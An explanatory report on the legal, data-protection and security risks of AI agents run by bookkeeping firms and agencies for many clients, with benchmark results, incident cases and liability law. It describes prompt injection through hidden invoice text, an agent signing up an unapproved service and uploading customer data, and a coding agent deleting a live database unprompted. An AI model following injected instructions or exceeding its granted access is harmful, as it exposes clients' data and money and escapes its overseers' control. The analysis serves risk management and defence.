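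A model supplier's log may also collect prompts from payroll, tax and email work in one place. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, suggests that the model's log hold almost no content, perhaps only each request's origin and type, while the controller keeps fuller, separate records for each task. The firm could then investigate a mistake without leaving the supplier a copy of everything.

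The ICO discusses agents' memory mainly as a problem of accuracy and security. An error in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions, and correcting it may take anything from a simple reset to changes in the model. If an agent has wrongly stored that a client's barista left in March, the error may return after the firm corrects the payroll record. When she asks for a correction, the firm therefore has to check the agent's memory too.

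### When the agent picks a new service in the middle of a task

Now suppose the agency's agent finds that many of the 20,000 email addresses contain typing errors. It searches the web, finds a mailing-list cleaning service that nobody at the shop or the agency has heard of, accepts the service's terms and uploads the whole list.

The agency has probably engaged a sub-processor without authorisation. The service is handling the customers' data for the shop's campaign, and the shop had no chance to object. A general authorisation wouldn't help, because the agency would still have to tell the shop before adding each sub-processor. A clause allowing "data-cleaning tools" wouldn't help either, because the EDPB wants the controller to know who each sub-processor is.

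Present law treats AI agents as tools, so the upload is the agency's own act. The agency's best defence is that engaging a company takes a decision and no person made one, but the agency made the decision that mattered when it let the agent search for services and send them data. If the vendor's staff had set up the search instead, the vendor would have engaged the service, and the agency would still be responsible to the shop for what the vendor did.

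The terms that the agent accepted could make things worse if they lack the promises that Article 28 requires or allow the service to keep the addresses for its own marketing. In the latter case, the service would be a controller, and the agency would have given 20,000 people's details to a third party. The AEPD warns that agents may give consent or enter contracts on a user's behalf by mistake or because of an attack, and says they should not be able to give consent without some control.

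The bookkeeping firm breaks a different part of Article 28 if its agent does the same with a list of the café's suppliers. As a controller, the firm doesn't need the café's authorisation under the article. But it must choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees and have a contract with them, and it has done neither.

In both cases, the intermediary should find out quickly what the service has kept. A processor must tell the controller about a personal data breach without undue delay. The controller must then notify the regulator, normally within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. Lawyers could argue over whether an upload by a working agent is a "breach of security", but the agency would be unwise to wait for the answer before telling the shop.

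### An approved list or notice afterwards

The simplest protection is to limit the agent to a list of approved services. The AEPD recommends a catalogue that records each service's version, reliability and suitable uses, with tighter limits for particular tasks. For example, an agent answering questions about tax rules doesn't need the web if the firm has given it an up-to-date collection of those rules. The shop can approve the list once and object to additions before they take effect.

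The agent may do a worse job if the best tool isn't on the list, and the list needs maintenance. Online services often change their terms without notice, so the AEPD wants controllers to review them throughout the life of the system, and suggests that agents could help. A list also gives little protection if it has 500 entries that nobody has examined, or if it includes a service that passes data to others of its own choosing.

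A weekly report of the new services an agent has used can't replace a list the shop approves in advance, because Article 28 gives the shop a chance to object to *intended* changes. A report on Friday can't stop an upload that took place on Tuesday. Reporting afterwards is more convenient, since the agent can use whatever it needs. Supporters can also say that a small shop seldom objects to anything and gets more use from a prompt report than from a long list it signed a year ago, which is probably true of many shops. The report is useful as a check on the list.

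The agent can have more freedom when no personal data leave the firm. It could look up a tax rate on any site if a filter removes names and addresses from what it sends. The AEPD suggests filtering data between an agent's steps, and requiring a person to act before data go to third parties or leave in bulk. For the mailing list, the agent would stop and ask. The agency could then correct the addresses with its existing software, or propose the new service to the shop and wait. Two requests a week would add up to about 100 a year, which is manageable. Twenty a day would be a sign that the list of approved services is too short.

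### How California's rule differs

The California Consumer Privacy Act has a similar role called a *service provider*, which handles personal information for a business under a written contract that restricts what the provider may do with the information. The law covers fewer clients, because a company generally counts as a "business" only if its annual revenue exceeds about $26.6 million, it buys, sells or shares the information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing such information. Most of the bookkeeping firm's 80 clients would be too small to qualify.

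In California, a service provider that brings in another company must notify the business and bind that company by a written contract. It doesn't need the business's prior authorisation, as it would in Europe. But if an agent uploads a customer list to an unknown service without the required contract, that service isn't a service provider under the law, and the upload might count as an unlawful sale or sharing of the data.

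California also lets vendors do more with the data they receive than the GDPR does. A service provider may use personal information it receives from a client internally to improve its service to that client, as long as it doesn't use the information to perform services for somebody else. An agent vendor could therefore use the shoe shop's list to correct faults in the shop's own campaigns. Under the GDPR, the vendor would risk becoming a controller if it did that without the shop's instruction.

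## What goes wrong when one agent serves many clients

An agent that works for 80 clients can repeat one mistake in all their books. It can also carry one client's information into another client's work, and anyone who tricks it or steals its access may reach many clients at once.

Little of the evidence on these failures comes from accounting firms or agencies that use agents on clients' accounts; most comes from laboratory tests and security incidents at other kinds of business.

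### How often agents get the accounts wrong

Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, built a test of month-end bookkeeping with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent. In its July version, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, such as reconciling two records, posting bills or explaining why costs had risen. Each request was short and didn't list the files the agent would need. Accounting experts wrote about 14 pass-or-fail criteria for each task, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of them.

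Scores have risen a good deal since then, though some of the rise may come from the change of tasks. The current version has 100 tasks, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* puts Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 71.5%, just ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon (70.7%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (70.4%). Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that agents "cannot yet reliably close the books", because the best models get only a small share of tasks completely right on the first try. Someone has to find the errors in a partly correct reconciliation before it is much use.

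Benchek and colleagues also examined 74 poor attempts by the three best models of July to see why they failed. Depending on the model, 59% to 79% of the failures were errors of reasoning, and none came from trouble using the software. Fable 5, for example, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. Muse Spark 1.1 found a $2,950 labelling mistake in a law firm's ledger but missed $23,500 in fees that the firm had wrongly recorded as an expense. A bookkeeper who read only the agent's answer might have thought the ledger was almost correct.

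The test is harder than ordinary bookkeeping because Mercor chose tasks on which earlier models had done badly, and the agents couldn't ask anyone questions. Agents should do better at sorting a café's card payments. *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants*, from Digits, which sells accounting software, tested models on that kind of work, using 2,000 transactions from four businesses. The best general-purpose model classified 81% correctly, or 87% with extra tools and instructions, and five such models beat the outsourced accountants who did the same job.

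Digits' own product came first with 97.8% accuracy, but Digits designed the test, so that lead deserves some suspicion. The comparison with people suggests that a firm that gave up its agent and outsourced the work could end up with more errors. The bookkeeping firm's 80 clients have 16,000 transactions a month in total, so 87% accuracy would leave 2,080 wrong entries and 97.8% would leave 352. Many would be harmless, such as printer ink filed under the wrong office cost, but somebody would have to find the ones that change a client's tax.

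### Tax returns

*TaxLab*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, tested nine models on 55 invented US taxpayers for 2025. The agent starts with only part of each taxpayer's information and has to notice what is missing, then ask a simulated taxpayer who answers only the exact question. Claude Opus 5.5 filled in every checked field correctly in 64.0% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached the right final result in 81.8%. The stronger models made most of their errors on a few topics. Opus 5.5's error rate on medical and dental expenses was 5.2 times its average, so a firm using it would benefit from checking that line on every client's return.

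*Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 on tax returns that accountants had written for an older test. GPT-6 got 38% of the returns entirely right without web search and 66% with it. Without web search, it got 83% of individual boxes right, but the boxes feed into one another, so one wrong figure can spoil a return. When *TaxCalcBench* introduced the test in 2025, the best models at the time got less than a third of the returns right.

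The same models did far better when they wrote a tax program instead of doing the sums themselves. Han and colleagues had each model turn the tax forms and instructions into code, then correct the code against sample returns. GPT-6's program calculated every unseen return correctly. Opus 5.5's got 85% or 95%, depending on how it made the corrections. (The published percentages fit 50 returns for the models working directly and 40 for the programs, so the two sets of results may not be exactly comparable.)

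Theodoro and Theodoro (2026), in *Priced, not passed*, reached a similar result with audits of invented Brazilian companies. They charged an agent the likely fine for each error it missed and 250 reais for each false alarm. On clean documents, the best agent's mistakes cost an average of 5,699 reais per company, against 108 for a strong set of fixed rules. On badly scanned documents, the gap was much smaller, at 5,986 against 4,937. In a later round, adding an agent to the rules found 9 more real errors and raised 123 false alarms. Having the model only read the scanned pages and leaving the checking to the rules cost less. Theodoro and Theodoro call their results exploratory, and some of the models they used were small, but this division of labour looks sensible for a firm with the software to do it.

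Tax research needs no access to a client's account. In Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench*, updated in September, Fable 5.1 led on 193 questions, mostly about US corporate tax. Models did best on calculations. Working out which rules and rulings applied was among the hardest tasks, and the bookkeeping agent does a small version of this whenever it decides whether a builder's bill is a repair.

| Test | Work | Best partial score | Best share entirely right |
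| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| APEX-Accounting, current version | Month-end bookkeeping | 71.5% of criteria | "A small share" on the first try |
| TaxLab | Preparing a return and asking for missing facts | 91.9% of checked fields | 64.0% |
| Han and colleagues, with web search | Calculating a return from complete facts | 89.0% of boxes | 66.0% |
| Tax Agent Bench | Corporate tax research | 77.6% | 49.2% |

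These tests measure agents working without a bookkeeper. People and software together may do better than either alone, but only if the accountant reads the software's work. Murray (2025) reports that in Choi and Xie's study, accountants who used generative AI closed the books faster and gave higher-quality service.

### The same error in 80 sets of books

Suppose a bookkeeper or an agent has a 5% chance of misreading a new tax rule. If 80 bookkeepers each read it for one client, about four clients will get the wrong treatment. If one agent reads it once and applies it to all 80, the average is still four, but there is a 95% chance that no client is affected and a 5% chance that all of them are. If each return takes an hour to correct, one person can correct four in an afternoon but would need two working weeks to correct 80, and all 80 clients might complain at once.

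Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. In July, Benchek and colleagues had each model try every task eight times. No model solved more than 21.5% of the tasks at least once, or more than 2.6% all eight times. An agent this inconsistent may treat the same kind of bill differently for two clients, so a bookkeeper can catch some errors by comparing their ledgers.

Comparing results doesn't reveal an error that the agent makes every time. Every model failed every attempt at 93 of the 160 tasks. Using a second model as a checker may not help much either, because different models sometimes make the same mistake. For example, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both gave the floor area of one new lease as the company's total.

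Using a program for the calculations removes the inconsistency, but all 80 clients are still at risk. Han and colleagues point out that matching a limited set of returns doesn't prove that a program is right for every taxpayer. If the program applies an unusual rule wrongly, it will make the same mistake for every client the rule covers.

### One client's information in another client's work

The café and the bakery both rent shops, and the bakery asks the firm whether its rent is too high. The agent searches the firm's files for a comparable rent and finds the café's lease. It tells the bakery that a nearby shop of the same size rents for $3,100 a month. The answer may be useful, but the firm has disclosed the café's rent to another client without anyone stealing it.

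An agent can mix up clients' information during *retrieval*, when it looks up passages that resemble the question. A bakery's lease looks more like another client's lease than like the bakery's own electricity bill, so a search across all clients will tend to bring up the wrong client's papers. The agent can also mix up clients if it saves a note to memory such as "rent is $3,100" without recording whose rent it is.

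A *cache* stores recent results so that the software doesn't have to work them out again. If the software files a result under the request alone, without the client's name, an agent that asks for "this month's unpaid invoices" while working for the bakery may get the café's list. In March 2023, a fault in caching software let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations.

Ordinary access controls don't catch these leaks easily, because the agent is allowed to read both clients' records. Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document doesn't necessarily include permission to send it on. They describe research systems that label each piece of data with its source and check the label before the data is sent out. These systems depend on accurate labels, and a summary that draws on two clients' files needs the labels of both.

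The IRS raised this risk in its June 2026 alert to tax practitioners. According to Current Federal Tax Developments, the alert describes a loss of privacy when "data generated for one client is repurposed by the program" to answer a question about another. It also mentions information about one client's tax issue being mixed with another client's related issue. The passages quoted there include no examples and no estimate of how often this happens.

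In January 2025, Sage, a British maker of accounting software, suspended its AI assistant after the assistant showed customers "unrelated business information", according to The Register's *Sage Copilot grounded briefly to fix AI misbehavior* (2025). Landymore, in Futurism, quotes a source who said that a customer had asked for a list of recent invoices and received data from other customers' accounts. Sage called the problem minor and denied exposing any invoices. The two versions don't quite match, but in both, one customer saw another's information.

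The work-management company Asana had a larger case in June 2025. A fault in its connection for outside AI tools could have let users see information from other organisations' accounts. Asana told about 1,000 customers that they might be affected and took the connection offline for nearly two weeks. Its customers are businesses of all kinds, so this is evidence about shared software in general.

Software vendors work mainly to keep one customer's data away from another's, but they treat the bookkeeping firm as a single customer, so all 80 of its clients' data may sit together in one account. Even if the vendor's separation works perfectly, it only keeps the café's rent from other accounting firms' clients, not from the bakery, which uses the same firm. Information could pass from one of the 80 clients to another in 6,320 ways, and a firm that tests a handful of them knows little about the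 rest.

Leaks of this kind are also easy to miss. The customer in the Sage case had asked for their own invoices and could recognise that some belonged to others, but the bakery's owner sees only a plausible figure for local rents.

### Instructions hidden in an invoice

A bookkeeping agent has to read documents from strangers. Suppose a supplier's invoice to the café contains an instruction, in tiny white letters, to change the supplier's bank details and email out a list of customers. A human bookkeeper wouldn't see it, but the agent reads text whatever its colour and may follow the instruction. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

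The attack works because, as Zhou and Zhang explain, an agent plans its next step from text that mixes instructions with untrusted data, while conventional software keeps the two apart. The agent can properly take the amount the café owes from an invoice, but the invoice has no authority over where the agent sends the firm's records. The model has to work that out from the meaning of the text, and an attacker can write text that looks like a normal request.

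The programmer Simon Willison argued in 2025 that the most dangerous agents are those that can see private data, read material from outsiders and send information out. A bookkeeping agent does all three in an ordinary day. So does the agent that the personal assistant uses in an employer's mailbox, where anyone who knows the address can send it text. The marketing agency's bidding agent is probably less exposed because it works mainly with numbers, though it could encounter hostile text if it reads rivals' web pages.

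An instruction hidden in one client's documents can affect other clients. If the agent's token covers all 80 clients, an instruction in an invoice sent to the café can make the agent act in the bakery's ledger. The instruction may also affect later work if the agent saves it in memory shared across clients. An agent that saves "this supplier now uses a different bank account" could apply the change for every client who buys from that supplier.

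Researchers have shown that such attacks work on ordinary office products. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant, send out information from a user's files without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

Attack success rates vary with the model, the safeguards and the number of attempts. In November 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of attacks from the security company Gray Swan. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts, at least one succeeded 33.6% of the time, and with a hundred attempts, at least one succeeded 63.0% of the time. When Anthropic tested the same model in a web browser with extra safeguards, about 1% of attacks succeeded.

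None of these tests used a bookkeeping agent, and several newer models released since then may resist better, so these figures are better evidence about the effect of repeated attempts than about the risk from an agent sold today. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would almost always have succeeded. The actual figure was 63%, which suggests that some attacks keep failing however often they are tried, while others eventually succeed.

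Even a low rate of successful attacks adds up when many clients share one agent. If one hostile document in 1,000 succeeds, and the firm's 80 clients receive 100 such documents a year between them, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.5% a year. If each client's agent can reach only that client's accounts, the café faces only its own share of the documents, and its risk is about 0.125% a year. If one agent can reach all 80 clients' accounts, any of the 100 documents could expose the café, and its risk rises to about 9.5%.

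### The theft of Drift's tokens

A thief who steals an agent's access doesn't need to trick the agent. The best-known example involved Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift's owner, Salesloft, held tokens that gave Drift access to these companies' other systems, especially Salesforce, where many businesses keep their sales and support records.

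According to Google's threat researchers, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August 2025. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations might be affected. The thieves searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, which people often paste into messages when they ask for technical help. Cloudflare, an internet security company, found 104 of its own access tokens in its stolen data and replaced them all.

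Salesloft later traced the theft to intruders who had been in its account on GitHub, a service that stores software code, between March and June. They then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, including the refresh tokens. The thieves had also used tokens from another Drift connection to read email in a small number of Google business accounts.

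Drift kept all its clients' tokens where one intruder could reach them, so the victims weren't protected by having separate tokens and not sharing passwords, as security advice usually recommends. The thieves also had a valid token for the software company Okta's Salesforce system, but Okta blocked them because it allowed connections only from known internet addresses.

Three months later, Salesforce cancelled the tokens of another supplier, Gainsight, after suspicious activity through its applications. Google said more than 200 customers' Salesforce systems might be affected. Both incidents mostly hit companies that had bought the software for their own use. An accounting firm in the same position would have had to tell its clients that someone had obtained their records through a product they might never have heard of.

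A case in South Korea is closer to that of an intermediary with many clients, though it involved no AI agent. In September 2025, a ransomware group broke into GJTec, a company that managed computer systems for other firms, and used it to reach those firms. The security company Bitdefender counted 28 victims, most of them in finance. They had trusted one outside business with access to their systems, as the café trusts its bookkeeper.

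### A worked sum for the 80-client firm

The number of clients one breach would affect depends partly on whether the firm's agent uses one shared login for all 80 clients or a separate token for each, which opens only that client's accounts. A client counts as affected if the thief can get into their accounts, whether or not the thief takes anything. This comparison assumes that nobody cancels the stolen login or token before the thief uses it.

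With the shared login, the answer is always 80. With separate tokens, it depends on what the thief finds. Someone who copies a token from a single log file gets one client. Someone who breaks into the vendor's store, as in the Drift case, gets all 80. If *q* is the chance that a breach reaches the whole store, and every other breach yields one token, the expected number is:

80 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) = 1 + 79*q*

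| Chance that a breach reaches the whole store | One shared login | 80 separate tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 80 | 1 |
| 10% | 80 | 8.9 |
| 25% | 80 | 20.8 |
| 50% | 80 | 40.5 |
| 100% | 80 | 80 |

Nobody has published a good estimate of *q* for bookkeeping agents, so the firm would have to guess. If it guessed 25%, separate tokens would cut the expected number from 80 to about 21. Splitting them among eight stores, each holding ten clients' tokens, would cut it to 3.25 if a thief who entered one store couldn't enter the others.

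The sum gives the number of clients exposed per breach, not per year, and the difference can be large. Suppose each credential has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year. The shared login then has a 1% chance of exposing all 80 clients, and each of the 80 separate tokens has a 1% chance of exposing one. Both arrangements expose an average of 0.8 clients a year. Switching to separate tokens would replace the 1% chance of exposing every client at once with a better than even chance of a small leak each year.

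Separate tokens do better than that in practice if each is less likely to leak than a shared password. That seems likely, because six people may know the password and one of them may have written it down, while staff never need to see a token. The firm is also more willing to act on a suspicion when it can cancel one client's token alone.

Separate tokens would give the firm more to manage, since one for each of its 240 connections comes to 40 per member of staff. Larger businesses already operate on that scale, and Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that found 144 software identities for every human one. But shared keys are common among businesses in general, and a six-person firm with no security specialist may well be more tempted to use a single login.

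## Who pays when the agent causes a loss

Suppose a forger emails the café an invoice for £60,000 of kitchen equipment, and the bookkeeping firm's agent pays it. The loss falls on the café first. Who bears it in the end depends on whether the agent's act binds the café, whether the firm must compensate the café, and whether the agent's vendor must compensate the firm. The firm can lose to the café in a claim and still recover almost nothing from the vendor.

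Courts have settled very little about who pays when an AI agent causes a loss. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the question of who answers for an agent's harm to consumers "wide open", and Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* notes that few cases on AI liability have reached the courts. Lawyers therefore mostly apply rules made for human helpers and simpler software.

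### Whether the agent's act binds the client

An intermediary can bind a client in two ways. It has *actual authority* if the client's words or conduct give it good reason to believe the client wants it to act. It has *apparent authority* if the client has led an outsider to reasonably believe that the intermediary is allowed to act, even if it isn't.

Say the café's owner lets the firm reorder up to 40 kilos of coffee at a time, and the agent orders 400. The firm had no actual authority for that order, but the importer may never have heard of the limit. If the owner once told the importer that the firm handles the café's orders, and 400 kilos isn't an absurd amount for a café, the café probably has to pay. The importer's belief that the firm had authority must come from something the owner said or did, so neither the firm nor its software can create apparent authority by claiming it in an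 email.

Under the same rule, an advertiser usually has to pay for an agent's excessive bids. The advertiser linked its account to the agency's, and the platform had no way of knowing that the advertiser and the agency had agreed on a lower limit.

Every U.S. state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) (UETA), a model law that covers contracts made by software, according to Proskauer's *Contract law in the age of agentic AI*. Under section 14, as it appears in the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two parties' programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. A program and a person can also form a contract.

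Section 14 doesn't settle whose contract it is. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments count acts by the person's human representatives and by the person's software, which they call a "tool". Both apply to the café's coffee order. The AI agent is the firm's tool, so the order is the firm's act, and the firm represents the café, so the order binds the café if the firm had authority. UETA leaves the question of authority to ordinary agency law. No court appears to have applied this reasoning to an AI agent used by an intermediary. The comments, which date from 1999, also cover the possibility of software that acts "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts free to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly.

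UETA's rule on errors doesn't help the café much. The official comments limit it to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's software, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100. If the software makes the mistake, the parties have to rely on their contract and the general law of mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests a broader reading, in which individuals may be able to cancel purchases made through an agent that gave them no chance to prevent or correct an error.

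That law sometimes releases a party from a contract if the other side knew about the mistake. When software makes the contract, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused trades at about 250 times the market price. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered what the programmer who wrote the winning side's software had known, and upheld the trades because he hadn't set out to exploit such a mistake. A court might struggle to apply this test to an AI agent, because nobody writes out its decisions in advance.

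UETA does not cover bank payments. US law on wire transfers generally lets a bank treat a payment as the customer's own if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that it had agreed with the customer. An agent with proper access to the café's account will normally pass that procedure, so the bank can leave the café to bear the £60,000 loss.

The client is also responsible for a wrong tax return. The café owes the correct tax whatever its bookkeeper's agent wrote, but it can sometimes avoid the penalty. In the UK, taxpayers can escape a penalty for an adviser's error if they show that they took reasonable care to avoid it. In the United States, reasonable reliance on a professional's advice about the law can excuse a taxpayer, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Boyle* (1985) that relying on an adviser to file on time does not. A federal appeals court applied *Boyle*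 in 2023 to a man whose accountant had failed to submit three years of electronic returns. The US Tax Court has also refused to excuse taxpayers who blamed their own tax software. No court appears to have decided whether a café whose firm passed on an agent's answer without checking it is closer to a taxpayer who relied on an accountant or to one who relied on software.

### What the client must prove against the intermediary

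Being bound by the agent's act doesn't stop the café from claiming its losses from the firm. It has up to four kinds of claim:

| Claim | What the client must show | How well it fits the forged invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of contract | The firm broke a promise, which caused the loss | Well, especially if the firm promised to pay only invoices the café had approved |
| Negligence | The firm owed a duty of care and broke it, which caused the loss | Well in England, but poorly in some US states |
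| Breach of fiduciary duty | The firm owed the client loyalty and put another interest first | Poorly, unless the firm gained from the payment |
| Compensation under Article 82 of the GDPR | A breach of data protection law harmed an individual | Not at all, if the café is a company that lost only money |

What the café has to prove depends on the wording of the contract. In most engagement letters, the firm promises reasonable care, and English law implies that promise if the letter omits it, so the café has to show what a careful firm would have done differently. If the letter says "we will pay only invoices you have approved", the café only has to show that it didn't approve this one.

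In the closest real case, which did not involve AI, an accounting firm for restaurants called RPT had authority to send money from the accounts of Coffee Capital, a Michigan company. A fraudster who had been reading their emails posed as one of Coffee Capital's principals and asked for $103,490.21, which RPT sent. RPT contacted Coffee Capital only when the fraudster asked for more. The case ended in the Sixth Circuit in December 2025 with RPT paying nothing (*Coffee Cap. & Dev., LLC v. RPT Restaurant Acct. Servs., LLC*).

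Coffee Capital had sued only for negligence. RPT suggested this was because their contract limited RPT's liability to a small amount. But under Michigan law, a client with a contract can sue for negligence only if the other side broke a duty "separate and distinct" from the contract, and the court found none that Coffee Capital could rely on.

The three judges gave different reasons. Judge Ritz thought that an accountant can't normally foresee a stranger's crime and so has no duty to guard against it. Judge Mathis thought the accountant had simply broken the promise to make approved payments, and that the remedy for this was under the contract. Judge Nalbandian found it "very strange" that a firm with access to a client's bank accounts could pay whoever asked and not be liable for negligence. He noted that the fraudster had used a misspelled email address, and that the FBI had counted 21,442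 cases of business email fraud in 2024, with an average loss of about $130,000. But Coffee Capital had raised that argument too late.

Nalbandian's reasoning would apply better to an agent. Anyone who lets software pay invoices can foresee that someone will send it a false one, and firms have had public warnings that hidden text can trick agents. The decision is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts, and the judges left open whether accountants might owe a separate duty in other circumstances. For now, an American client would be unwise to sue for negligence alone.

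English law lets clients sue a professional in both contract and negligence. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers, academics and a senior judge, published a detailed but non-binding statement on AI liability. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that the panel expects contract and negligence law to handle most claims about AI without new legislation. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* adds that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently, or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. For example, if most firms come to use software that spots forged invoices, a bookkeeper who still checks them only by eye may be negligent.

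If the forger got in because the owner ignored a warning about a hacked mailbox, a court could hold the café partly to blame and reduce what it recovers. A loss may also result from several people's carelessness, when no one person's is enough to cause it alone. The UKJT sees no reason in principle why a court couldn't then hold each of them liable for having "materially contributed". English courts have used that approach mainly in cases of industrial disease and medical negligence.

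A claim for disloyalty is a poor fit for a payment that was only careless. Ritz also quoted a Michigan decision's statement that no case in that state holds that accountants in general are fiduciaries. The claim would be stronger if the agent had steered the café to a lender who paid the firm a commission.

Article 82 mainly helps other people, such as the café's barista. If the agent emailed the café's payroll to the bakery, she could claim compensation from whoever broke the rules, including for distress. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a claimant must show actual damage and not just a breach, but that there is no minimum level of seriousness. A controller or processor avoids liability only if it proves that it wasn't in any way responsible. If several companies are responsible, she can claim the whole amount from any of them without working out which one made the mistake, and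 they then divide it among themselves.

A client can recover only what it lost, which is often less than it expects after a tax error. Suppose the agent wrongly deducts £10,000 on the tax return of the café, a small UK company. At the 19% rate, HMRC will ask for another £1,900, but the café owed that all along. Its loss is the cost of correcting the return, perhaps some interest, and the penalty, which for a careless error is at most 30% of the tax, or £570. If the agent had instead missed a £10,000 deduction and the deadline for correcting the return had passed, the café could claim the full £1,900 it overpaid.

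### Whether "the agent did it" is a defence

The firm might reply that it told the agent to pay only genuine invoices and the agent disobeyed. Air Canada's website chatbot misled a passenger about bereavement fares, and in 2024 the airline similarly suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

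Later decisions have been similar. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026 and rejected the defence that users could check the answers themselves. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) writes that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat agents as independent actors. Brinsa also describes a coding agent that deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company, in April without being told to. The agent used a powerful access token that somebody had left in an unrelated file.

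Under California's Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not assert that the AI caused it autonomously, according to the California Assembly analysis of the bill. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts, which calls the ban "narrow but targeted". It covers both the vendor and the bookkeeping firm that used the system.

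The law removes one defence but doesn't make the firm liable for everything its agent does. The café would still have to prove its case, and AGORA's *California AB 316* lists what the firm could still argue, including that something else caused the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that other people were partly at fault. If an invoice was forged, the firm could blame the forger. According to a California Legislature analysis, companies sued over AI had been relying on other defences, such as free speech, and the bill barred this one before it was "tested in court". No court appears to have ruled on AB 316 yet.

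English law reaches a similar result through different reasoning. An employer is *vicariously liable* for an employee's wrongs, meaning that it is liable even if it did nothing wrong itself. The UKJT concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for software, because software isn't a person who can commit a wrong. The café would therefore have to show that a person at the firm was careless, for instance in letting the agent pay new suppliers without a check. The exception is a *non-delegable duty*, such as a hospital's duty to its patients. Whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable even if they used the AI carefully, but the UKJT doesn't list bookkeeping as an example.

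Carelessness may be easy to prove if the software gave a warning. In *Cork v Smith* (2026), a solicitors' firm sent the English High Court a letter citing an insolvency rule that an AI tool had made up. Menzies (2026), in *AI in practice*, reports that the tool had warned the junior solicitor to check its answer against the legislation, but neither the junior nor the more senior colleagues who approved the letter did so. The court held the supervisors responsible for work they had delegated. The case concerned professional conduct and nobody sought damages, but an ignored warning like this would help a client suing over a similar mistake to prove carelessness.

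### What the vendor owes the intermediary

A firm that has compensated its client will want to recover the money from the vendor, but it has usually signed away most of its right to do so. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic each limited their total liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, and neither promised that the model's output would be accurate. Both offered an *indemnity*, a promise to cover a customer's losses from claims by others, but it applied to claims that their services infringed intellectual property and would not help a firm whose agent has paid a forger.

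A small bookkeeping firm more often buys its agent from a software company that uses a developer's model than from the developer itself. If the developer limits its liability to the software company to a year's fees, the company has good reason to set the same limit for the firm. A personal assistant who pays £20 a month would then get at most £240.

A liability cap only limits how much the firm can recover from the vendor. To recover anything, the firm must first show that the vendor broke its contract. This is hard if the vendor promised only to provide the service "as is". An agent that pays a convincing forgery may be working exactly as the vendor described.

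Courts may not enforce some liability caps. The Future of Privacy Forum notes doubts about whether US courts would enforce terms that put all the responsibility on users. Under English law, a business that relies on its own standard terms must show that a limit on its liability is reasonable. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), faulty software had led a council to overestimate its population and set its local tax too low. The supplier couldn't rely on its £100,000 cap, partly because it had £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a software supplier's cap because two experienced businesses had negotiated the contract. A six-person firm that clicked "accept" seems more deserving of protection, though California law may govern its contract. No court appears to have ruled on a cap in a dispute over an AI agent's payment.

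The café might try to sue the vendor directly, but they have no contract with each other, and Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says the issues become more difficult in that situation. The UKJT thinks that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for harm they couldn't foresee. But Pinsent Masons says that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without people, and A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that a developer who keeps updating an application may take on a duty of care. Both points apply more to a bookkeeping agent than to a chatbot. English courts are still reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses to someone who has no contract with the defendant.

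New EU rules on defective products treat software as a product and don't require claimants to prove carelessness. Member states must apply them from 9 December 2026. The café couldn't use them to recover the money it paid to a forger, because they compensate only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data. The EU has dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

### Following the forged invoice through the chain

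In the UK, the café should first ask its bank for a refund. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to refund individuals, charities and very small businesses that are tricked into making a bank transfer. They must refund up to £85,000, less an excess of up to £100. A café with fewer than ten staff would probably qualify and could get back at least £59,900. But the rules describe fraud in which the customer is deceived, and a bank might object that the forger deceived only the bookkeeper's software. That argument seems to be untested.

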